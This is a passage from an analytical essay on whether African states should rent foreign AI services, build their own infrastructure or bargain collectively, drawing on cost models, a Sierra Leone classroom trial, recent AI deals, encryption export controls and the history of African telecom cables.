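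Cost is a reason to build jointly. Barasa argues that no single African country has enough work for its own AI infrastructure to justify building alone. But sharing a data centre means trusting the government that hosts it, and Barasa thinks people underestimate how hard it is to coordinate. African states also compete with one another for foreign investment in AI, and each can usually reach a deal with a foreign company sooner than with its neighbours.

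## The case for buying AI services from abroad

One argument for deals with foreign companies is that an African state loses more by going without good AI than by depending on a foreign supplier for it, and that the loss is more certain. George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, reports that sub-Saharan Africa lacks nearly 6 million health workers. Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 patients, less than a quarter of the World Health Organization's threshold for a shortage. If AI could help fill that gap, a clinic is worse off every day it lacks AI, while the foreign supplier may never cut off service.

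A government that builds a data centre to do what an existing one in Europe could do has less money left for clinics, schools and power lines. Private investors are unlikely to make up the difference. African AI start-ups raised $14 million in the third quarter of 2025, about 0.03% of the world total (Okolo 2026, *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*).

Some of the most active promoters of this view, including the US government and the AI companies, have a commercial interest in it. But a finance ministry can check most of the economics itself.

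### Why renting is often cheaper than building

Many of a data centre's costs grow more slowly than the number of chips in it. Even a small one needs a grid connection, backup generators, guards, and engineers on call at night. A hyperscaler spreads these costs over far more chips and can usually buy each chip for less.

Idle chips are probably a bigger problem for a small state. Suppose a GPU and its share of the building cost $40,000 and last four years, or about 35,000 hours. Each useful hour costs $1.43 if the chip is busy 80% of the time, but $5.71 if it is busy 20% of the time. A hyperscaler can keep its chips busy because it has customers in many time zones, whereas Kenya's clinics, courts and tax offices mostly work at the same hours. A ministry that uses a hosted model typically pays per request, so it isn't charged for the hours when it makes none.

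Chips also go out of date quickly. If a government had decided to buy Nvidia's V100s when they came out in 2017 and spent two years on the tender, it would have received them about a year before Nvidia released their successor, the A100.

The argument is weaker for an organisation with steady demand, such as a bank that screens payments day and night, because its own chips would seldom be idle. It is also weaker for inference than for training. Vota (2026), a critic of dependence, accepts in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Floor* that Africa cannot realistically own the training of the most advanced models this decade, and calls national superclusters "mostly a way to sell Nvidia chips". But Vota cites a McKinsey projection that inference will take up more than half of AI compute by 2030, much of it at smaller sites near users. African companies could more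 plausibly run such sites.

Some governments go beyond building their own infrastructure and adopt data localisation laws, which require certain data to be stored or processed inside the country. Foreign suppliers must then build locally or leave, and a small economy has few customers to share the cost of building. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) says that extreme measures, such as banning foreign cloud providers, can harm innovation, competitiveness and digital trade, especially in smaller economies. It cites a 2021 study by Cory and Dascoli for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. This funding doesn't make the finding wrong, but the finding is about restrictions, and a state can build its own data centre without banning foreign providers.

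Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, also model the trade-off. In their model, a government divides a budget among data, compute, models, and fitting AI to local languages and values. Each extra dollar spent on compute adds less control than the one before, and less still where institutions are weak. The government should stop spending when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, so a poor state with many urgent uses for money may do best to spend nothing.

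The government also chooses how open to be to foreign services, on a scale from 0 (self-sufficiency) to 1. Openness O brings a benefit of g·ln(1 + kO), which rises more and more slowly, and an exposure cost of pO, which rises steadily. If α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty and λ is its sensitivity to risk, the best level of openness is

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

provided this falls between 0 and 1. A country should therefore be more open when foreign services offer it more (a higher g), and less open when exposure is more costly (a higher p). This is a way of organising the argument and doesn't settle it, since the answer depends on the numbers. Singh and Sengupta apply the model to India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have far more to spend than most African states. The steady exposure cost is also a simplification, as they acknowledge. Losing one foreign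 service may be a nuisance, but losing the last one when nothing local remains could be a disaster.

### The Gemini trial in Sierra Leone

Foreign AI is worth buying only if it does some good, however cheap it is. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) gives fairly good evidence that it can. It describes a randomised trial in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone's Port Loko District, with 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half of the classes to use Gemini, Google's AI model, while the others had ordinary lessons. Teachers in both groups received the same one-day training.

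Teachers in the Gemini classes were to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of the four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours. The teacher introduced a topic, students worked on it in pairs at a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed it. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions and rarely gave solutions. Oxford MeasurEd, a research consultancy, set the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

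The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The report equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure in years looks larger because students there typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

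Students who started ahead in maths gained more, with the effect rising by 0.195 for each standard deviation. If the average gain applies to an average student, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

The trial compared Gemini with ordinary lessons, so it measures the combined effect of the model, the devices, the pair work and the lesson plan. It does not show whether a smaller model on a local machine would have done as well, or whether more teachers would have been a better use of the money. A charity, EducAid, stationed a monitor at each school to charge devices and help with faults, and a national programme would have to pay for similar help. The final tests came at the end of the term, too soon to show whether the gains last.

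Google led the research, and its charitable arm and the Gates Foundation helped pay for it. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance, which limited their ability to choose a flattering result, but their data is not public, according to the AEA RCT Registry.

Six weeks into the trial, the Gemini app switched the students to a newer version of the model. The schools didn't have to buy or install anything, which is an advantage of renting. They also had no say in the change, which would matter more for a tool that gives medical advice. It would take a separate trial to find out whether a nurse with an AI tool will give safer doses, because that can't be inferred from better maths scores.

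### Agreements between African governments and AI companies

Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 17 February 2026, according to The New Times' *Rwanda-Anthropic AI deal targets health, education gains*. The terms Anthropic has published include:

- access to its Claude model and a programming tool, Claude Code, for government developers, with training and an unstated amount of API credits
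- support for the health ministry, including its plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its work on malaria and maternal deaths
- the terms of a 2025 education agreement, with 2,000 Claude Pro licences for teachers and AI training for public servants.

Rwandan officials told The New Times that the agreement strengthens data protection safeguards. But George points out that the public announcement doesn't explain how the agreement deals with data handling, prices after the credits run out, or Rwanda's right to leave. A ministry needs all three details to compare the costs of buying and building.

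In September 2026, Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on AI skills, research, safety and public-sector uses (Nyambura, *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*). That month, Egypt was preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on computing, skills and start-ups (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*).

Other agreements go through donors. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in money, technology and technical support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is $50,000 per clinic. In May, Anthropic and the foundation pledged $200 million over four years for health, education and other work, in Africa and elsewhere. Anthropic's half consists of technical support and credits for its own model.

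George compares such credits to tied aid, which recipients had to spend on the donor country's goods. The OECD estimates that tying aid could raise the cost of a project by 15 to 30%. A ministry with free credits can still use another model, but by the time it has to pay, it will have built its software, training and records around the first supplier. The price during the free period is therefore a poor guide to the long-term cost.

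### The American AI export programme

The US government wants American companies to sell much more AI abroad. In Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025, President Trump told the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" AI packages. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* lists their contents as chips and servers, data systems, models, security software and cloud services. The program excludes Chinese companies and technology, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher.

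Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the programme's rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. Groups of companies submitted 78 package proposals from April to June 2026, three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The department named the first 33 groups on 16 November. It now calls the programme the American SI Exports Program, for "super intelligence", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

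American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of the packages. The chosen groups get priority government support, faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November, companies can also apply for support for a single deal without offering the whole stack.

U.S. officials present American AI exports as good for both sides. The United States gets jobs, sales and AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values", in the words of Under Secretary William Kimmitt, quoted by the U.S. Department of Commerce. A department notice adds the aim of making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Buyers, officials say, get secure systems from a trusted partner, and possibly help with financing. Munga (2026) argues in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* that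 the United States needs African partners too, starting with Kenya.

The benefit is clearer for the United States than for an African buyer. A buyer that chooses an American package over a Chinese one depends less on China and more on the United States. The faster reviews are valuable only because the Commerce Department controls exports. On the day the department named the 33 groups, it also announced new limits on AI chip sales to data centres in countries under arms embargoes, and licence requirements for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

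The programme may also change little. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the programme to approve deals that companies would make anyway. If that happens, most of the support will probably go to markets richer than Africa's.

### The expected cost of a cutoff

Critics object that studies measure AI's benefits only while the service is working. Vota describes access that a foreign regulator can revoke as "a subscription with a kill switch" and cites the US order that took an Anthropic model offline in June 2026.

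Defenders of buying can reply that the cost of a cutoff should be multiplied by its probability. Suppose a health ministry rents an AI tool for its clinics. All the numbers here are illustrative:

- The tool brings benefits worth $10 million a year after fees.
- The probability of a cutoff is 5% a year, and a cutoff lasts three months.
- A cutoff costs the ministry $2.5 million in lost benefits, plus $15 million in disruption because clinics have stopped keeping paper records and staff are out of practice.

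The expected loss is 5% of $17.5 million, or $875,000 a year, which is small compared with the $10 million benefit. The ministry can also pay to reduce the loss. Suppose printed manuals and regular drills cost $200,000 a year and cut the disruption from $15 million to $3 million. Running an equally good tool in the ministry's own data centre costs an extra $2 million a year and, on a generous assumption, removes the risk of a cutoff completely.

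| Expected cost per year, $ million | 5% yearly risk | 20% yearly risk | 40% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent with no backup | 0.9 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Rent, with manuals and drills | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Own data centre | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

On these numbers, owning is better than renting without a backup once the yearly risk passes about 11%, but it is better than renting with manuals and drills only once the risk passes about 33%. A critic who compares owning with renting without a backup therefore overstates the case for owning.

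This reply works well for a service people can do without for a while. If Sierra Leone's schools lost Gemini for three months, their maths classes could go back to ordinary lessons, which the comparison classes had all along. The reply works less well for a hospital that has given up its own records system, where the disruption could outweigh many years of benefits.

The calculation also treats each service separately, although one order from a foreign government could stop the clinics' tool, the tax office's software and the banks' fraud checks on the same day. Nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of a cutoff. It may depend on how much damage the cutoff would do, since a government looking for leverage has more reason to threaten a state that would suffer badly. If the threat works, the harm is whatever the state gave up to keep the service running.

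## The case for bargaining over terms instead of seeking independence

Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Center on AI Governance, told reporters that African digital sovereignty "cannot mean total independence from global AI supply chains". According to iAfrica, she wants stronger control over sensitive data, better procurement rules, clearer accountability for foreign providers, and investment in local infrastructure and skills. A state that followed this advice would keep buying from abroad but try to negotiate better terms.

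Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute takes a similar view in Zawya's *Why no African country will be self-sufficient in AI*. She worries about "asymmetric dependence", in which leaving a supplier is costly and the state has little bargaining power. She says governments lose control mostly through routine contracts for systems that they cannot audit, adapt or replace. Her employer's donors include Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud services to governments, but a cloud company is unlikely to want the tough contracts and easy exits she favours.

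Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, makes the most specific proposal, which is that African states should start by negotiating as a bloc. She wrote in July 2026, after the US government had ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend two models for foreign nationals and lifted the order on 1 July. She also considers requiring suppliers to host their models locally, adding suppliers from other countries, and building AI capacity across the continent. Continental capacity could take five to ten years, and in her view only negotiation works on the same timescale as decisions about access. She does not claim that negotiation is the most powerful option in the long run.

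The June suspension lasted 19 days, and African governments would have struggled to agree on a common position in that time, let alone negotiate with Washington. They could, however, influence the rules for the next suspension, for example by asking for notice or an exemption for hospitals. Even if those negotiations took two years, they would be quicker than building an African alternative.

### What each side can do if talks fail

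A buyer's bargaining power depends largely on what it and the seller would each do without a deal. Suppose a health ministry would get $10 million a year in benefits from an AI service that costs the supplier $2 million a year to provide. A deal creates a gain of $8 million a year, and the price determines how the ministry and the supplier share it.

Assume that both sides know these figures, are equally patient and equally skilled at bargaining, and that the supplier earns nothing from this ministry if talks fail. The two sides then split evenly whatever the deal adds to what they could get without it. This is the simplest case of a model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

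If the ministry has no alternative, each side gets $4 million and the price is $6 million.

Now suppose a second supplier offers a weaker service, worth $5 million a year after its fees. The ministry would have to spend $2 million a year adapting it to local languages and treatment guidelines, so this alternative is worth $3 million a year. A deal with the first supplier adds only $5 million to that. The ministry gets its $3 million plus half of the $5 million, so the first supplier's price falls by $1.5 million a year, to $4.5 million, even though the ministry never uses the second supplier.

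Forming a bloc does not help by itself. Ten identical ministries with no alternative would create a gain of $80 million and keep half, or $4 million each, the same as each would get by bargaining alone. But if they can share the cost of adapting the second supplier's service, each pays $0.2 million and has an alternative worth $4.8 million.

| $ million per ministry per year | Value of alternative | Price | Ministry's gain | Supplier's gain | Ministry's gain if the supplier takes three-quarters of the split |
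|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, one supplier | 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Alone, second supplier available | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| Bloc of ten, second supplier available | 4.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

Assuming equal skill is generous, because a hyperscaler has more lawyers, more capital and better political access than a small state, according to ICTworks, a site about technology in international development. The last column shows that the second supplier is worth more to a weak negotiator, at $2.25 million a year, than to one as skilled as the hyperscaler, at $1.5 million.

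Some economists instead assume that a threat to leave matters only if leaving would be better than the deal already on offer. The lone ministry's $3 million alternative would then have no effect, because the ministry already gets $4 million, but the supplier would have to match the bloc's $4.8 million alternative. The case for a bloc is stronger under this assumption.

African states could also try to make leaving more costly for suppliers. This is difficult because the continent accounts for so little of the world's cloud use. Tech Policy Press's *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* argues that South Africa's market and minerals would allow it to set conditions by itself, such as making compute providers keep usage logs and check that customers meet safety standards. The market offers more direct leverage than the minerals. Foreign companies have done most of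 the mining of Africa's critical minerals, according to the Social Science Research Council, and a restriction on ore would affect cloud companies only through several other industries.

### Terms worth asking for

A ministry can take part of its gain as protection instead of a lower price. It could ask for:

- notice before a cutoff, long enough for clinics to bring back printed manuals
- continuity and escrow clauses, under which the supplier deposits its code with a third party and a local company may run it if the supplier stops
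- audit rights, covering logs, model versions and test results
- local support staff who can repair faults and answer a regulator's questions
- portability, meaning the right to take away both the data and any model fine-tuned on it, in a form that another supplier can use.

European law already requires some of these terms. Since January 2025, EU banks and insurers have had to include audit rights and a transition period on exit in their contracts for critical technology services. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let cloud customers start switching providers with at most two months' notice. An African government could copy clauses like these into its own procurement rules without negotiating with anyone, although a supplier might then decide not to bid.

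Protection against a political cutoff is rarer. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It also promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if a court made it suspend those operations. Its standard contract terms have included the promise to contest orders since September 2025. Microsoft's list of covered governments includes no African ones, only those of the EU, countries joining it, the members of the European Free Trade Association, the United Kingdom, Monaco and the Vatican.

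Europe is a large market, and Microsoft acknowledged in its announcement that European governments might fund home-grown alternatives. As the bargaining model would predict, Microsoft offered better terms when its customers had other options or might soon have them.

Even these terms offer limited protection. Microsoft promises to contest an order, but not to disobey it. PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* reports that when French senators asked a Microsoft executive about American demands for data, he said "a binding order from a U.S. court could prevail". The same would presumably apply to an order to suspend a service. The backup code is useful because Europe has companies with the data centres and engineers to run it. Many African countries would have to develop that capacity first. A similar clause for an AI model would have to cover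 its trained parameters, and an export control could forbid the supplier from handing them over. A supplier also can't promise 90 days' notice of an order that takes effect immediately.

Contract terms therefore work best against a supplier's own decisions, such as raising the price or retiring a model. For example, ICTworks notes that the public documents for OpenAI and the Gates Foundation's clinic programme do not specify where the model will run or who will keep a version adapted to Rwandan data after 2028. If the underlying model is closed, the adapted version is of little use without it, so Rwanda would need a portability clause giving it the right to keep using both. That right is easier to get before a pilot begins than after a thousand clinics rely on the tool.

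Kenya has shown that an African state can get a foreign government to change the terms of an agreement. In December 2025 it signed a five-year, $1.6 billion health agreement with the United States. An earlier draft would have given American agencies access to Kenya's national health database under US law. A consumer group sued, the High Court suspended the data-sharing part, and nearly 50 African civil society organisations demanded fairer health deals. The parties amended the agreement so that Kenyan law prevails, and the Court of Appeal later temporarily lifted the suspension.

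ICTworks concludes from this and other cases that countries can gain sovereignty more cheaply by judging contracts well than by owning computers. The evidence is weaker than ICTworks suggests, because only the Kenyan health deal clearly ended in better terms. Ghana, Zambia and others turned their health deals down, and Kenya's talks with Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 about a data centre stalled.

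### The comparison with encryption in the 1990s

Abdillahi's main precedent for collective negotiation is the end of US export controls on strong encryption, which she attributes to open-source software, commercial demand and European collective action. In her account, the EU secured freer access for its members, and African states benefited later without having shaped the result.

US law classed encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a licence for each product and customer, and officials could refuse one even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere (Diffie and Landau, 2005, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*). From 1992 officials gave faster approval to products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a key, and a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Abdillahi describes a world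 in which foreigners got weaker products than Americans did. But making two versions was expensive, so the controls also limited strong encryption inside the United States, which gave American companies and customers a reason to oppose them.

Much of the pressure that ended the controls was domestic. Online commerce needed encryption, and programmers were sharing code that officials could hardly stop at a border. Foreign companies advertised their products as "ITAR-free", or free of US export controls, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. A federal court ruled against the restrictions in May 1999, CIOL reported that year. A bill to loosen them had passed five House committees when Vice President Al Gore announced new rules that September. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest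 in freer exports, but the dates support their account.

The dates do not fit Abdillahi's argument well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, allowed American companies to export any encryption product to private users in all destinations. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes an exception for countries the United States associated with terrorism, then including Libya and Sudan. Businesses in the rest of Africa therefore gained access at the same time as businesses in Europe.

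The EU announced its own liberalisation five months later, in June 2000. In July the United States removed the remaining licence requirements for the EU and eight other countries, none of them African. This change covered government buyers and ended the waiting period for a technical review. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (2000) said the change would "track with" the new European rules. Abdillahi is right that this last step favoured Europe and followed European action.

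American policy also influenced encryption controls in other countries. In 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that included the EU's members, to exempt mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. European governments moved away from the American position after reports about ECHELON, a US-led surveillance network. The American decision to loosen export controls in January 2000 weakened supporters of strict controls in other countries, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

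European pressure thus mattered less than Abdillahi says, and it worked partly because European companies could take sales from American ones. The White House cited the competitiveness of US industry as a reason for the July change. An African Union position on access to AI would have no comparable industry behind it. Encryption software also kept working once copied, but a supplier can turn off a model that runs on its own server. Open-weight models, which users can download, are more like encryption software in this respect.

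### Whether African governments can negotiate together

Barasa wants African governments to buy AI jointly, though she warns that coordinating would be difficult. Domestic politics also favours acting alone. ICTworks points out that a finance minister can announce a deal with Microsoft this quarter, while the African Union is still drafting its next strategy.

In the worked example, joining the bloc raises a ministry's gain only from $5.5 million to $6.4 million a year. If the ministry has no service while the bloc negotiates, a delay of more than about eight months leaves it worse off over five years than if it had not joined. A short contract in the meantime would reduce that loss.

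The supplier also has a reason to break up the bloc. It earns $16 million a year from ten ministries that negotiate together. If it gave one of them the service for free, at a cost of $2 million, and the other nine then lost confidence and signed separately, it would earn $20.5 million. Free credits for a single government could break up the bloc even if the supplier doesn't intend it.

African states have nevertheless had some success acting as a bloc. In March 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust ordered 220 million doses from Johnson & Johnson for African Union members, with an option on another 180 million. The African Export-Import Bank guaranteed up to $2 billion, so the manufacturer could count on being paid. But the first shipments arrived only in August, eight months after Britain began vaccinating. At the United Nations in 2023, African states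 won a committee vote of 125 to 48 to start work on a tax convention that most rich countries opposed. The UN vote is a weaker precedent for bargaining with suppliers, because states have no vote in a company's decisions.

Trade talks with the European Union went worse. West African and East African states negotiated as regional groups, but Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Kenya ended up with separate agreements because they stood to lose their duty-free access to the European market. The poorest members lost little by refusing because they would keep that access anyway. A group negotiating over AI could split in the same way if one government has generous credits from a supplier and its neighbour has no offer.

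Abdillahi considers the African Continental Free Trade Area the most credible vehicle for a common position. However, it exists to lower trade barriers between its members and has no common trade policy towards outsiders. The European Commission negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU, and African governments would have to give some institution a similar mandate for AI.

The African Union's AI strategy could be a starting point. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, sees it as a way for states to coordinate their positions before the final stages of international talks. But Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* argues that the strategy blurs who is supposed to regulate whom, because it places foreign technology companies beside African governments as "Development Partners". Smaller groups may find agreement easier. In July 2026, six French-speaking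 West African countries adopted a shared framework for governing AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*). But an advocacy group, Niyel, led that initiative, and agreeing on principles is easier than holding out together against a supplier.

ICTworks suggests an easier form of cooperation, in which governments write the same audit, data and exit clauses into every separate AI deal. Each minister could still sign alone, without waiting for the others. Pan African Review adds that governments should publish the full terms of their AI partnerships. A ministry that knows what a supplier conceded to a neighbouring country can ask for the same terms without negotiating as part of a bloc.

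## Undersea cables and telephone networks: who controlled them and what changed

Advocates of African ownership expect the foreign owners of AI infrastructure to use it for political ends. This expectation can be checked against the history of telecommunications. Foreign companies have owned many of Africa's connections to the rest of the world since 1879, when a British telegraph cable linked Durban and Zanzibar to Aden. Foreign powers used cables for political ends, most clearly in wartime. In peacetime, the more common harm was high prices, often charged by companies that African states owned.

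### Telegraph cables and the war of 1914

British companies owned most of the world's undersea telegraph cables in 1900, and Britain censored news from South Africa during the Second Boer War (1899–1902). *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (2019), by the historian Heidi Tworek, describes how this made French and German officials fear that Britain would use its cables against them too. Germany responded by building its own network. In January 1913 it connected its colonies Togo and Cameroon to a German cable, which made telegrams much cheaper. Its Colonial Office also invested heavily in wireless stations, which didn't rely on cables that an enemy could cut.

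The main African station was at Kamina in Togo. The German company Telefunken built it between 1911 and 1914 to exchange messages with Germany, over 5,000 km away, and pass them on to Germany's other African colonies.

On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war, a British ship pulled up five German cables in the English Channel and cut them. This left the wireless station at Kamina as Togo's only link to Germany. The acting governor offered to keep the colony neutral, but the Allies refused, according to Omniatlas' *Sub-Saharan Africa 1914*. The BBC's *The Race To Kamina Wireless Station* (2014) recounts that the Germans burnt the station down as British and French troops approached. The colony surrendered on 26 August.

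Germany owned both the cables and the station but lost them in about three weeks because Britain controlled the sea and the Allies had more troops nearby. Britain's network was much harder to cut. According to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain but only five to isolate South Africa. Britain also had most of the equipment for cutting and repairing cables. Owning its cables protected Germany's messages from British censors in peacetime, but keeping a network running during a war required spare routes and a navy.

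Headrick (2012) argues in *The Invisible Weapon* that the telegraph and radio served peace in quiet times and became political tools and weapons when relations worsened. If that is right, decades of reliable service from a foreign supplier are weak evidence of what its government would do in a crisis.

### Calls between neighbours after independence

Colonial governments mostly built lines between a colony's capital and its administrative centres, to keep control of the territory, according to Nuruddin's *Models for the Development of Regional Telecommunications Networks in Africa*. They built few links between colonies. Long after independence, a call from Lagos to Accra still went through Europe. Peter Gbedemah, the head of a telecoms company, complained about this in ITWeb's *Bring the dollars back to Africa*. He said French-speaking countries generally sent their calls through Paris and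 English-speaking countries through London.

A company that relayed calls between two other countries charged a transit fee. *Methodological Note on Transit Rates* (1998), by the secretariat of the ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, says these arrangements often "mirror colonial relationships". Britain's Cable & Wireless, for example, still carried calls for former British colonies. The fee averaged about 45 US cents a minute in nine sub-Saharan countries in 1996. Capacity on a busy fibre route could cost as little as 0.1 cents a minute, though few African routes had enough traffic to justify such a cable.

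American carriers earned as much as 42 cents a minute in Eastern Europe in 1994 but only 17 cents by 1996, presumably because new cables and other carriers gave customers a choice. In Africa they still earned 40 cents. Carriers also often tied customers into long contracts and kept their real prices secret, so an African operator could not find out what its neighbour paid. The proposal that African governments publish the terms of their AI deals addresses the same kind of secrecy.

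African governments had meanwhile tried to build a network that bypassed Europe. At a 1962 meeting in Dakar, 115 delegates planned the Pan-African Telecommunications Network (PANAFTEL), which would connect African countries directly. By 1990 it had 39,000 km of radio links and 43 international switching centres, compared with the 20,000 km of lines and 18 centres originally planned.

However, few people used the network. The connection from Kenya to Nigeria carried 2,000 minutes of calls in 1990, or less than six minutes a day. The planners had no record of demand, so they raised their forecasts by half to allow for calls they assumed people would make once they could. International funding ended in 1992, partly because the existing links earned too little.

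Nuruddin attributes the low traffic largely to a lack of trade between African countries, but prices probably mattered too. A three-minute call from Benin to another West African country cost $13.72 on average. The equivalent call from Zimbabwe to another southern African country cost $2.40, and a call from the United States to Canada cost $0.90. African operators, mostly state-owned, set the African prices. The cheaper northern and southern parts of the network were also the ones that lasted, although heavy traffic can itself lower prices.

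Politics still affected the network under PANAFTEL. Some governments used their cooperation as leverage for unrelated goals, and the link between Kenya and Uganda stopped working after relations between the two countries broke down. A state that shares a data centre with its neighbours would take on a similar risk.

### SAT-3 and the national monopolies

In April 2002 a fibre-optic cable called SAT-3 opened between Portugal and South Africa, with landing points in eight other African countries. It was the main test of whether modern cables would make communication cheap. Jagun (2008), in *The case for "open access" communications infrastructure in Africa*, counts 36 investors, 12 of them African. Telkom South Africa had 20% of the capacity that Jagun could trace, more than any other investor, while France Telecom had 12%.

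Each member sold the cable's capacity in its own country. In most of the countries Jagun studied, the national operator was also the only company that could legally provide international connections. It ran the landing station, where the cable comes ashore and joins the domestic network. An internet provider in Luanda therefore had to buy from Angola Telecom even if another member charged less in its own country.

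The members had little reason to sell more capacity. They had already paid for the cable, and cheap capacity would have helped companies that competed with them for telephone and internet customers. In June 2003, traffic used less than 3% of what the cable could eventually carry.

State-owned Angola Telecom charged around $20,000 a month for a connection of one megabit per second (Mb/s), too slow for a single high-definition video. In late 2006 it still charged $14,400, and satellite connections were sometimes cheaper. In Cameroon, as in the bargaining example, an alternative lowered prices before any wholesale customer had used it. The state operator, Camtel, began advertising fibre connections in 2003, two years before it connected its first wholesale customer, and its satellite rivals responded by cutting their prices by about 35%. When they later undercut Camtel, it reduced its own price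 by more than 40%.

The price of capacity on the same cable also varied widely from place to place. In 2006, SAT-3 capacity cost 5.5 times as much in South Africa as in Réunion, a French island, and more than twice as much as in Mauritius, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Telkom's costly Réunion* (2006). A regulator set the tariff in each place, and South Africa's was the most generous to its operator, so foreign ownership of part of the cable can't explain the difference.

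Selling the national operator to foreigners would not have solved the problem by itself either. France Telecom was the main shareholder in Senegal's operator, Sonatel, which expanded the country's capacity from 42 Mb/s in 2002 to 1,240 Mb/s by 2007. Sonatel's prices were lower than those in the other three countries Jagun studied. But it remained the only company selling international capacity, and its 1 Mb/s internet service cost 240% more than France Telecom's in France.

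Prices fell much further when cables began to compete. Telkom's exclusive rights to SAT-3 in South Africa expired in late 2007, and it began to lower its prices before a private cable, SEACOM, arrived in July 2009. SEACOM cut the unit price by around 40%, and another cable, EASSy, cut it by a further 40% a year later, according to Capacity Media's *New subsea cables are here but how low can prices go*. If each cut is measured from the price just before that cable arrived, a $100 connection would have fallen to about $36.

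*Anchoring the African Internet Ecosystem* (Kende, 2020), a report for the Internet Society, gives later prices for Kenya and Nigeria, where several cables were already competing by 2012.

| Country | Sellers of fibre capacity | Earlier price for 1 Mb/s per month | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | One | $20,000 (2002) | $14,400 (2006) |
| Ghana | One | $6,000 (2002) | About $2,000 for members of the internet providers' association, up to $6,000 for others (2006–07) |
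| Cameroon | One, with satellite rivals | $6,250 (2003) | $2,200 for the best negotiators (2006) |
| Kenya | Several | $262.50 (2012) | $25.53 (2020) |
| Nigeria | Several | $450 (2012) | $27.45 (2020) |

The table exaggerates the effect of competition. Bandwidth became cheaper worldwide in these years, and the Kenyan and Nigerian prices are for much larger connections. I have halved the Ghanaian and Cameroonian prices to give a price per Mb/s, because the operators sold 2 Mb/s connections. The South African figures are better evidence because each fall followed the arrival of a particular cable.

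### The dispute over EASSy

East African operators began planning EASSy, the Eastern Africa Submarine Cable System, after a business summit in 2002. Governments wanted to avoid another SAT-3. NEPAD, the African governments' joint development programme, therefore insisted on open access, under which every licensed operator could buy capacity at the same price whether or not it had invested in the cable. The Mail & Guardian reported that one member of the EASSy consortium had suggested outsiders could pay cost plus 25%.

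Kenya wanted private companies to run the EASSy cable and refused to sign NEPAD's protocol, arguing that the plan gave governments too much control. The Mail & Guardian's *No Eassy walk to cable freedom* (2007) quotes an unnamed analyst who said the Kenyans also thought the protocol gave South Africa "the whip hand". Twelve countries had signed by the deadline in November 2006, but EASSy's operators broke away from NEPAD's programme.

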